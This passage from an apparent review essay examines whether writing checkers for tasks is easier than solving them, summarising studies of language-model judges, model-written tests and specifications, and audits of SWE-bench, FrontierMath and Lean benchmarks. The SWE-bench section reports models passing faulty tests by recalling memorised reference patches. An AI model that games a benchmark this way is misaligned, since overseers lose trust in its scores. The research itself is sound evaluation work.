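If the leap-year function wrongly returns "yes" for 1900, a test based on the existing code will also have "yes" as its expected answer. The test can detect a later change but not an existing bug. A model that relies on its own knowledge could catch this bug, but if its knowledge of leap years is wrong, nothing outside the model will reveal the mistake. Some systems try to avoid such mistakes by having one model write several versions of the program and using the answer most of them give. Mughal and Bilal consider this the weakest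 kind of comparison between programs, because versions by the same model are less independent than programs by different people.

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle worked without any written description of what the program should do. The reviewers estimate that their search may have missed about four eligible studies, which would be enough to reverse this narrow majority if all four relied on descriptions. Either way, about half of these oracles depend on something other than stated requirements, such as what the code already does or what a model has learned.

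Thirty-eight of the studies report weak or missing checks, which let faults through, and 11 report oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. Mughal and Bilal caution that researchers may not report every type of failure equally often. Only 13 studies planted faults in a program to see whether the oracle caught them, while 52 compared the model's oracle with one already known to be right. That comparison can miss a weakness that planted faults would expose. For example, the relation between 29 and 151 degrees looks sensible, but a routine that always returns 0 satisfies it.

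Two identical tests can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on where their expected answers came from. For example, a test requiring a leap-year function to return "no" for 1900 may be based on the rule in the function's documentation or on a model's guess, and the code doesn't show which. Of the 35 studies that relied on a written description, 23 used ordinary prose, such as requirements, code comments or documentation. In those studies, somebody had already worked out and written down what the software should do, and the model turned that description into tests.

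## Language models as judges of answers and as authors of checkers

A language model given a written description can write a checker in the form of tests, or it can read one finished program and judge whether the program fits the description. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well models do each job, and some have also compared judging an answer with producing one.

### Marking their own proofs

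*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions step by step. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or depended on an earlier mistake. They marked 58 per cent of the steps as right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely right.

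Each model also judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The optimists would expect this, and Pandit and colleagues infer from it that a checker may not need to be as capable as the solver.

This comparison favors the judge, though. Suppose a model writes ten steps and gets six right. If it calls all ten correct without reading them, it agrees with the annotators on six, so its judging score equals its solving score. If it catches even one mistake without rejecting a correct step, its judging score is higher.

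Balanced accuracy is a stricter measure. It averages the share of right steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a judge that approves everything scores 50 per cent. Over all the steps, including those by other models, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's results imply that it accepted nearly every right step but caught only about 44 per cent of the wrong ones. The older GPT-4.1 scored 56 per cent, hardly better than a judge that approves everything.

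Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models, and the weaker ones approved almost every step. Models that were better at solving very hard problems were generally better judges, which suggests that a judge needs some of the solver's skill. A small open model also judged much better when it could reason at length before answering, but a majority vote over up to 16 verdicts given without long reasoning barely helped.

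### Checking by solving again

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the problem, the solver and the judge for problems with a single right answer. Each of 15 models served as both solver and judge on more than 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges saw a proposed solution but no answer key.

Stronger solvers made mistakes that were harder to catch. One judge with 72 billion parameters rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak solver but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. Weak solvers contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong ones tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The advantage of checking over solving can therefore shrink as solvers improve, unless the judges improve too.

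Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers. The link was close on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematical problems even the most capable judges levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found part of the reason in the judges' written reasoning. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. On the hard problems, 39 per cent of the false rejects contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

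This result fits the sceptics' view, since these judges were using the knowledge a solver needs. Filtering answers with a judge still helped in some cases. On a set of moderately easy mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 10.3 percentage points below the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, but the gap fell to 2.5 points when a stronger model, GPT-4o, filtered both models' answers. Filtering added little when the solver was already strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard.

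Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and open models with up to 72 billion parameters, all much weaker than GPT-5, so their exact figures are out of date. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models, which caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the stronger solvers.

### Judging one answer and writing down all of them

A language model acting as a judge gives one verdict at a time. Chen and colleagues asked whether a model that judges well can also write a checker, such as an answer key or test suite, that gives the right verdict on every candidate answer. They built four kinds of task and determined the right verdicts without using a model as the judge.

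In the simplest task, the model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". As a judge, it said yes or no to each word in turn. As an author, it had to list every word that fitted the rule. Another task used lists of whole numbers with rules such as "is prime". For both tasks, a short program computed the exact set of acceptable answers.

The third kind used HumanEval+, a collection of 164 short Python programming problems with demanding tests. Chen and colleagues gathered 1,560 programs that passed these tests and 904 that failed. As a judge, the model received a problem's description and one program and classified the program as correct or incorrect. As an author, it wrote a test suite from the description alone, and a computer ran the programs against it. The last kind asked for all the words that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists under a given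 meaning.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Suppose five of the 15 words contain a double letter, and a model lists four words, three of them correct. Its precision is 3/4, the share of its listed words that are correct. Its recall is 3/5, the share of the correct words that it listed. F1 is twice the number of correct words listed, divided by the sum of the number of words the model listed and the number it should have listed. Here that is 6/(4 + 5), or 0.67. A perfect list scores 1.

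These are the scores of four models in the open Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters:

| Task | Judging, F1 | Writing the key or tests, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a spelling rule | 0.60–0.77 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Numbers that fit an arithmetic rule | 0.94–1.00 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Correct programs | 0.74–0.90 | 0.31–0.59 |
| Words with a given meaning | 0.33–0.79 | 0.15–0.25 |

Every model was better at judging than at writing. With the spelling rules, larger models were better at both, but the gap stayed between 0.25 and 0.34. The written lists were very poor. Copying out all 15 words would have scored a little under 0.5, about as well as the largest model.

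The test suites were far too strict. They rejected 94 to 98 per cent of the wrong programs but accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of the correct ones. On a second collection of 378 programming problems, they accepted 21 to 44 per cent of correct programs. Changing the instructions did not fix this. When Chen and colleagues tried four ways of asking for a suite, one model's suites accepted between 29 and 51 per cent of correct programs.

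For programs, the judging scores are less impressive than they look. A judge that called every program in the collection correct would score about 0.78, higher than two of the four models. The largest model beat that baseline with a score of 0.90, but its test suites accepted only 42 per cent of the correct programs.

The synonym scores are the least reliable, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms and models lost marks for listing them. Chen and colleagues therefore base their comparison on the other tasks.

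### Restating a rule

The models did far better when Chen and colleagues asked them to write a short Python function that took a word and returned true or false, instead of judging the words themselves and listing those that fitted a spelling rule. A computer then applied the function to the 15 words. Every function ran, and the three smaller models scored between 0.98 and 1.00.

A model with 3 billion parameters could therefore write a nearly perfect checker for a set that it could not list. It had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply the rule to every word in a single pass, and the computer took over that part. This case fully supports the optimists, since writing the checker was easier than solving the task.

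But the rule was in the instructions, and the model only had to translate it into Python. In the sceptics' examples, the hard part is finding the rule. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a model could infer a rule from examples alone, which would be closer to those cases.

A test suite is also a program that accepts or rejects answers, but someone writing one for a sorting program can't just copy a rule from the description. They have to choose particular lists and work out the correct output for each.

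### Why missing answers survive review

People who distrust a model's answer key might ask a second model, or a person, to review it. Chen and colleagues argue that review is much better at removing wrong entries than at restoring missing ones.

Suppose the answer key for "name a prime number below ten" lists 2, 5, 7 and 9. A reviewer who checks each entry will see that 9 is 3 × 3 and remove it, but nothing in the key prompts them to test 3. To find out that 3 is missing, they have to work out the set again, which is the task the author got wrong. That takes a few seconds for primes below ten, but a list of all the words that mean "glad" may have no obvious end. Even a reviewer who never misjudges a word can't confirm that the key is complete without trying every candidate or knowing how many answers there should be.

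Chen and colleagues tested how well language models correct answer keys. They took 240 synonym keys and either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones. A 7-billion-parameter model caught 71 per cent of the added words and restored 10 per cent of the deleted ones. A 72-billion-parameter model caught 86 per cent and restored 38 per cent. But the larger model also proposed more than five extra words for each key that had nothing missing, so it restored some of the deleted words only because it proposed so many.

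GPT-5.1, a stronger model, had an easier job because it was given the spelling rule and all 15 words. It restored 64 per cent of the deleted words, but it also proposed additions to 54 per cent of the keys that were already complete. That 10-point difference could be due to chance, whereas the difference for wrong entries was 30 points, which is well beyond chance. The reviewers worked alone, and Chen and colleagues accept that several reviewers, or one told how many right answers there are, might do better.

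Missing answers in a key can also reduce how much a model learns from training on it, though the model can still learn a good deal. Chen and colleagues had a model write keys for problems such as "give a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5". The keys contained 93 per cent of the right answers and few wrong ones. A small model trained on them by reinforcement learning answered 95.3 per cent of new problems correctly, compared with 88.8 per cent before training and 97.2 per cent after training on perfect keys.

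For synonyms, the written keys contained only half of the right answers, and the loss was much larger. The small model gave a WordNet synonym 73 per cent of the time after training on these keys, compared with 91 per cent after training on WordNet itself. This comparison favours WordNet, because WordNet was also used to grade the final answers. The 72-billion-parameter model fell from 74 to 70 per cent after training on the flawed keys. Whether a poor checker helps therefore depends partly on how good the solver already is.

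### Wrong expected outputs

The strict test suites had enough tests. Chen and colleagues examined a separate set of 164 suites written by a 14-billion-parameter model. Only 15 crashed, while 115 ran but rejected the reference solution, the known-correct program supplied with the problem. In those 115, the model had typically chosen a sensible input but written the wrong expected output for it.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness by hand. In *Nexus*, they had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests for seven collections of programming problems, then sorted the bad tests by cause. In six of the collections, 80 to 91 per cent of the bad tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. In the seventh, none had an invalid input.

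A wrong expected output does more damage than a wrong verdict, because a judge that misjudges one program can still be right about the others, while a test suite with one wrong expected output fails every correct program. If a model gets each expected output right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 35 per cent of its ten-test suites will be free of errors. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano got 72 per cent of the individual outputs right on HumanEval, but only 16 per cent of the tasks when they scored each task as a whole. Part of the gap between judging and writing may therefore come from the number of outputs an author has to get right at once.

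Huang and colleagues built Nexus, a system in which four copies of a model, each with different instructions, first criticise the proposed tests. The model then writes its own version of the program and runs the tests against it. When a test fails, the model sees the error message and tries to correct the expected output. With these steps, GPT-4.1-mini's score on HumanEval rose from 27 to 66 per cent of tasks, but on the hardest collection it reached only 6 per cent.

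The second program is a pseudo-oracle, so the method needs a solver to write a checker and can miss a mistake that the tests and the program share.

### Filtering and repairing the suites

Chen and colleagues filtered out any suite that rejected the reference solution. Before filtering, the Qwen suites rejected 58 to 81 per cent of correct programs. The remaining suites rejected 5 per cent or less, and still caught 83 to 92 per cent of the wrong programs.

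The filter discarded most of the suites. Between 20 and 39 per cent of the Qwen suites survived, and 5 per cent of those written by Mistral-7B, a weaker model. A quarter of Mistral's surviving suites accepted every program, right or wrong, because the filter removes suites that are too strict but doesn't detect those that are too lenient.

Most of the discarded suites could be repaired. If a suite for a function that finds the largest number in a list expects 5 for the list 3, 8, 5, running the reference solution gives 8, which can replace the 5. Chen and colleagues did this to every wrong expected output. The share of the 164 suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 21 to 69 per cent, and the repaired suites still caught about 95 per cent of wrong programs. For Mistral-7B, the number of usable suites rose more than tenfold.

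Most of the remaining suites required something the description never mentioned, such as an error message for an unusual input. Replacing an expected value cannot correct such a test.

The repair shows that the models could choose test inputs that exposed faulty programs but failed to work out the correct outputs. Finding the correct output for an input is what the program has to do, so the sceptics are right that the missing part of the checker was a solution. The optimists can reply that one solution repairs the checker for every other attempt at the problem. When nobody has a solution, neither the filter nor the repair is possible, though a worked example or two could still serve as a weaker filter.

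Even after filtering or repair, some suites rejected correct programs because the programs were written differently from the reference. The low false-reject rates were measured on programs by two Qwen models. When Chen and colleagues collected 1,781 correct programs from other model families, the rate rose from 1 to 6 per cent for one set of filtered suites. For repaired suites it rose to between 8 and 16 per cent, depending on which model had written the suites.

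Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve a key on its own. They asked it for a key ten times, pooled all the answers and had the same model judge each one. The result was no better overall than a single attempt, although the method should have combined the variety of ten attempts with the model's greater skill as a judge. The ten attempts together found at most 55 per cent of the right answers, and the model was a poor judge of its own wrong suggestions.

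### Tests that copy faulty code

When programmers have no reference solution, they often let a model write tests from the code they already have. Such a test can copy a bug in the code, as in the leap-year case. When somebody later fixes the bug, the test fails, and they have to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could catch. They then gave a model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write tests for the changed lines.

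Between 8 and 17 per cent of the generated tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would have counted against a fix. Only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code, which revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. The balance may be worse in practice, because current tools discard generated tests that fail on the code being tested, and only those tests can reveal a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them in order to count them.

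After several later changes to the project, 83 to 91 per cent of the bad tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. The faults were artificial and small, and people who check every generated test would presumably catch some of the bad ones. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite an earlier study of short functions, in which tests written from faulty code found about 14 per cent of faults, compared with 25 per cent otherwise.

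The model received the code as its main guide to the intended behaviour, so these results show what happens when a checker takes its answers from the solution it is supposed to check. They don't show that models are unable to work out what code should do. The tests take very little effort to generate, but they can't supply knowledge that the code lacks.

### Stronger models and time to reason

Chen and colleagues tested mostly small open models and had them write each key or suite in one attempt, without reasoning first. Companies often produce keys and tests this way because it is cheap, but the results may be a poor guide to the best that models can do.

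Chen and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Without reasoning, the gap between judging and writing for the spelling rules was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Opus. The two models' test suites accepted 36 and 44 per cent of correct programs, barely more than the best small model's did.

When the models were allowed a small amount of reasoning, the gap for the spelling rules almost vanished (0.01 for GPT-5.1 and 0.04 for Opus). A model that can write out its reasoning can apply the rule to the 15 words one at a time, as the Python function had done for the smaller models.

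Reasoning improved test suites less reliably. On a sample of 80 problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Opus's suites accepted from 49 to 79 per cent. Those suites scored an F1 of 0.86, below Opus's 0.96 as a judge. GPT-5.1's share fell from 39 to 32 per cent, which could be chance, so the result shows only that reasoning didn't help it. In this study, the models couldn't reason at length or run their tests and correct them. Both companies have since released newer models, and Opus's improvement suggests that some of them would narrow the gap further.

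There is also some evidence against the gap. Chen and colleagues cite Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that language models were better at writing expected results for tests than at judging which expected results were right. Chen and colleagues reconcile this with their own findings by arguing that writing one expected result is much easier than writing a suite that has to treat every correct program fairly. If they are right, the optimists' best course is to ask models for small pieces of a checker and test each piece separately.

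### Formal specifications

A formal specification states the rule for every input at once, so its author does not have to work out expected outputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested whether models can write such a specification for each of the 164 HumanEval problems in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq).

One problem is to sort only the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on in a list and leave the others where they are. For the list 9, 1, 2, 3, the right output is 3, 1, 2, 9. A specification must require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, that the numbers in the other positions do not move, and that the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order.

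Yang and colleagues gave each model the problem's description and a working Python program, and asked for a specification. They then tested it in four stages:

- Rocq had to accept the specification as valid code.
- A model had to prove that the specification accepts the right output for one test input.
- The model had to prove the same for all the test inputs, about 756 per problem on average.
- The model then tried to prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs. If it succeeded, the specification was too lenient and failed.

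Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best. Of its 164 specifications, 128 were valid code, 100 passed the first test and 46 (28 per cent) passed every test. The share that passed every test was 15 per cent for GPT-5 and about 1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, the weakest model.

The score reflects skill at proof as well as at writing specifications, because a specification passes only if a model can prove things about it. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with 164 specifications written and reviewed by people with years of experience in theorem proving. Gemini, the best prover of the six models tested, completed all the proofs for 50 of the specifications, or 30 per cent. Nearly all the specifications were presumably correct, so most of the failures were in the proofs. A model that wrote equally good specifications might score no more than 30 per cent.

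Gemini's 28 per cent is therefore not far below what the experts' specifications achieved, and the other 72 per cent of its specifications weren't necessarily all wrong. The 36 that Rocq rejected were certainly unusable. The 46 that passed are probably sound, though ten wrong outputs are a weak test of whether a specification is too lenient. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 82 are right.

Part of the difficulty was the language: Yang and colleagues report that models more often invented invalid Rocq code than misunderstood what the program should do. That fits the experiment with spelling rules, in which even small models wrote valid checkers in Python, a language they have seen far more of. Errors of this kind tend to become less common as models improve. In Yang and colleagues' study, which includes no model released after 2025, the share of valid specifications rose from 15 per cent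 for GPT-4o to 78 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The experts' work also gives the sceptics some support. Writing and reviewing the 164 specifications took several person-weeks, although the programs were short exercises that already had working solutions.

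## What audits of expert-written checkers found

The specialists who wrote the Rocq specifications had working programs to compare them with. People who build benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems, often have a similar advantage because they know the answer to each problem. But in 2026 several groups re-examined well-known benchmarks and found a great many faults, which suggests that knowing the answer is not enough to write a faithful checker.

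### Tests that require one particular repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer has already resolved the issue with a set of code changes, called a patch, which serves as the reference solution. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes its own patch without seeing the tests used to check it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and the rest check that the patch has not broken anything else.

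In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen SWE-bench for unfair tasks, such as those whose tests were so specific that they rejected correct repairs. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

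That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked the tasks most likely to be faulty. The 82 tasks make up 16 per cent of the 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362, which o3 could solve reliably. Their tests accept at least one patch but may also accept wrong ones. Choosing tasks that a model fails helps auditors find tests that reject correct patches, but it is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones.

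In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The original fix added a helper function called get_annotation, which the issue doesn't mention, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests check its behavior.

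In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks involves a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The original patch fixed three issues, but the task describes only that the function misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

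A model that has memorized the original patch can pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task needed a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later release of the software had introduced that parameter. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce the reference patch or details of the task description for some tasks. The faulty tests therefore favoured models that had seen the answer over models that could only work out a correct one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

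### Four kinds of fault

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter used the tasks, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent of the 731. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

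The faults fall into four main kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail that the description doesn't, such as a function name | False reject |
| Underspecified description | The tests require behaviour that a solver could not reasonably infer | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests skip part of the requested feature | False accept |
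| Misleading description | The description points to different behaviour from what the tests require | False reject, and sometimes a false accept |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last kind, from a project called OpenLibrary. The description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail and one that wrongly used two spaces would pass.

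The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tasks with lenient tests produce fewer failures.

### What maintainers would accept

Finding false accepts requires examining answers that passed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. METR did not tell them whether a model or a person had written each patch.

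The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR treated 68 per cent as the best achievable result and scaled the models' scores to match. For example, a model whose patches they would accept for 34 per cent of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. METR concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

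Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and a faithful checker would have rejected them. Others worked, but the maintainers found the code too long or out of keeping with the project's style. Accepting these was correct if the task was only to fix the bug, but wrong if it was to write a patch that the project would use, which the tests are much less suited to checking.

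The maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so their verdicts aren't a firm standard either. METR therefore tried a more lenient measure, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, and found a similar gap.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the style problems. The maintainers worked on old issues, without the automated checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

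METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. When it checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, it found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hardest for o3.

For every patch, the maintainers recorded how long the review took and estimated how long they would need to write a proper patch themselves. Comparing the two times could show how much easier it is for an expert to judge a solution than to produce one, which Christiano's everyday examples don't measure. METR's account of the study doesn't include this comparison.

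### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

A programming task usually has many correct solutions, which makes answers harder to check. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, mostly avoids this problem by asking mathematical questions with a definite final answer that a computer can check. Expert mathematicians wrote the questions, and others vetted them. A typical question takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

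On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced, on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch had not yet confirmed the errors by human review but believed that most were real. It released a corrected version on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

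Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, relays remarks from Epoch that models' rankings stayed much the same on the corrected version but all their scores were higher. Digital Applied infers that many of the errors had caused the benchmark to mark right answers wrong. Removing 12 problems could explain only a small rise. Even if a model had solved 175 of the 350 problems and none of the 12 removed, its score would go from 50 to about 52 per cent.

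These errors support the sceptics in a different way from the SWE-bench audits. An expert has to solve the problem to write its answer key, so a mistake in the solution goes into the key. The checker then rejects correct answers and accepts only the expert's wrong one. Some of the errors were in the questions, where the author had to state a difficult problem precisely enough that only one answer was correct.

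### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can check a proof without an answer key, but someone has to write the formal statement of the problem, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that includes 1,642 open research problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

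One of these corrections concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1. The Lean definition required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But Lean gives a coefficient of 0 to any power that doesn't appear, so the coefficient of x³ in this example is 0, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the polynomial's highest power.

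In 252 of the 291 cases, the original statement was accurate and explicit, and the person or program that translated it into Lean made a mistake. In another 23, the original left out a condition that specialists take for granted. In the remaining 16, the original was wrong.

Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, but they miss some errors. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a proof could pass without establishing the real result.

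Lean's conventions cause some of these mistakes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, note that in Lean, 2 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 2 minus 3 in the natural numbers. They ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their later versions, about 10,000 statements in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of them false alarms or repeats of the same problem in another version. In 398 cases, the checks proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample.

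Errors in the statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Two AI provers proved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other two. On a set that contained weakened statements, scores fell after the corrections.

### Which problem did Erdős mean?

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still open, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

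In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, to prove Erdős Problem 124, and Lean accepted the proof. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Anh Nguyễn started in 2025, Bloom wrote that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appears in two problem collections from 1997, and the harder one, from a 1996 paper, seemed to remain open. Bloom wondered if Erdős had miswritten the problem in the later collections.

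Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misstatement that nobody noticed until the AI system found a trivial proof. Bloom is more generous, since Erdős did ask the easier question in print. Lean could confirm the proof of either version, but it could not be used to determine which one mathematicians cared about. Problem 480 contained a plainer error, requiring m to be nonzero instead of n.

A larger trial had similar difficulties. A Google DeepMind system attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, and proved or disproved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. One of the other three uses the word "density", which has several mathematical meanings. The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and it is still open for a third.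 *h1* (October 2026), a paper on another AI prover, reports proofs of eight statements from the collection, two of which had to be corrected first.

But formal statements also provide some of the best evidence that writing a checker can be easier than solving the task. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. They took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures and used software to draft the other 18, which Bloom then checked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68, in attempts that cost more than $220,000 in computing. Bloom's review required expert knowledge of the problems but not their solutions, and the same statements can be used to check every later solver.

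The difficulty also depends on the subject. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark on integer sequences, have a relatively low risk of being misstated because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated objects rely on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any definition can change the statement's meaning.

A checker can be harder to write when solutions are objects rather than proofs. Another Epoch benchmark asks for objects such as graphs or algorithms, and has a custom checker for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom call these checkers labour-intensive and error-prone. In July 2026 Epoch withdrew two of the problems because the checkers for them would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

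### One answer and the whole boundary

The SWE-bench faults have a common cause. A reference solution is one correct solution, but a checker has to accept every correct solution and reject everything else. The original pylint patch shows one way to display the declared types. To write fair tests, an engineer also has to think of other ways, such as a function with a different name or no new function at all, and test only what they all have in common. The engineer must also anticipate patches that look right but fail in some case, because the reference solution doesn't show where other people will go wrong.

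The experiments with model-written test suites showed that running the tests on the reference solution can't reveal most of these faults. Every original patch in METR's study passed the benchmark's tests.

In the mathematical benchmarks, the experts instead made mistakes in solving the problems or stating them precisely. The boundary between correct and incorrect submissions is simple once the question or formal statement is right and, in FrontierMath's case, the author has found the answer.

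### Tests written for another purpose

OpenAI partly defends the programmers because they wrote their tests to confirm one particular change, in a project where they could discuss unclear points with colleagues. They weren't trying to define every acceptable solution for people who had only the written description. The SWE-bench audits therefore show what happens when people reuse tests for a new purpose, and engineers who set out to write faithful tests might do much better. OpenAI recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

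This defence is weaker for SWE-bench Verified, because three engineers had already checked each task for such faults, though they were choosing tasks rather than rewriting tests. It doesn't explain the errors in FrontierMath, whose contributors wrote both the questions and the answers for the benchmark.

A second reply is that models now make faults easier to find. Epoch used AI in its review and published its corrections a month after the first announcement. Google DeepMind regularly uses its prover AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and most of the proofs and disproofs it finds expose a misstatement.

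People still have to confirm what the models report. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for faults in 92 problems with known labels. It caught 91 per cent of the faults, but about three-quarters of its warnings were wrong. A prover also exposes a misstated conjecture only if it can prove or disprove the faulty version, so a misstatement as hard to settle as the real one can go unnoticed.

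Models seem to be weaker at finding tests that are too lenient. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents judged low coverage to be the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. Missing tests are hard to spot because nothing in the material under review points to them.

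## Simulators, planning models and open-world tasks

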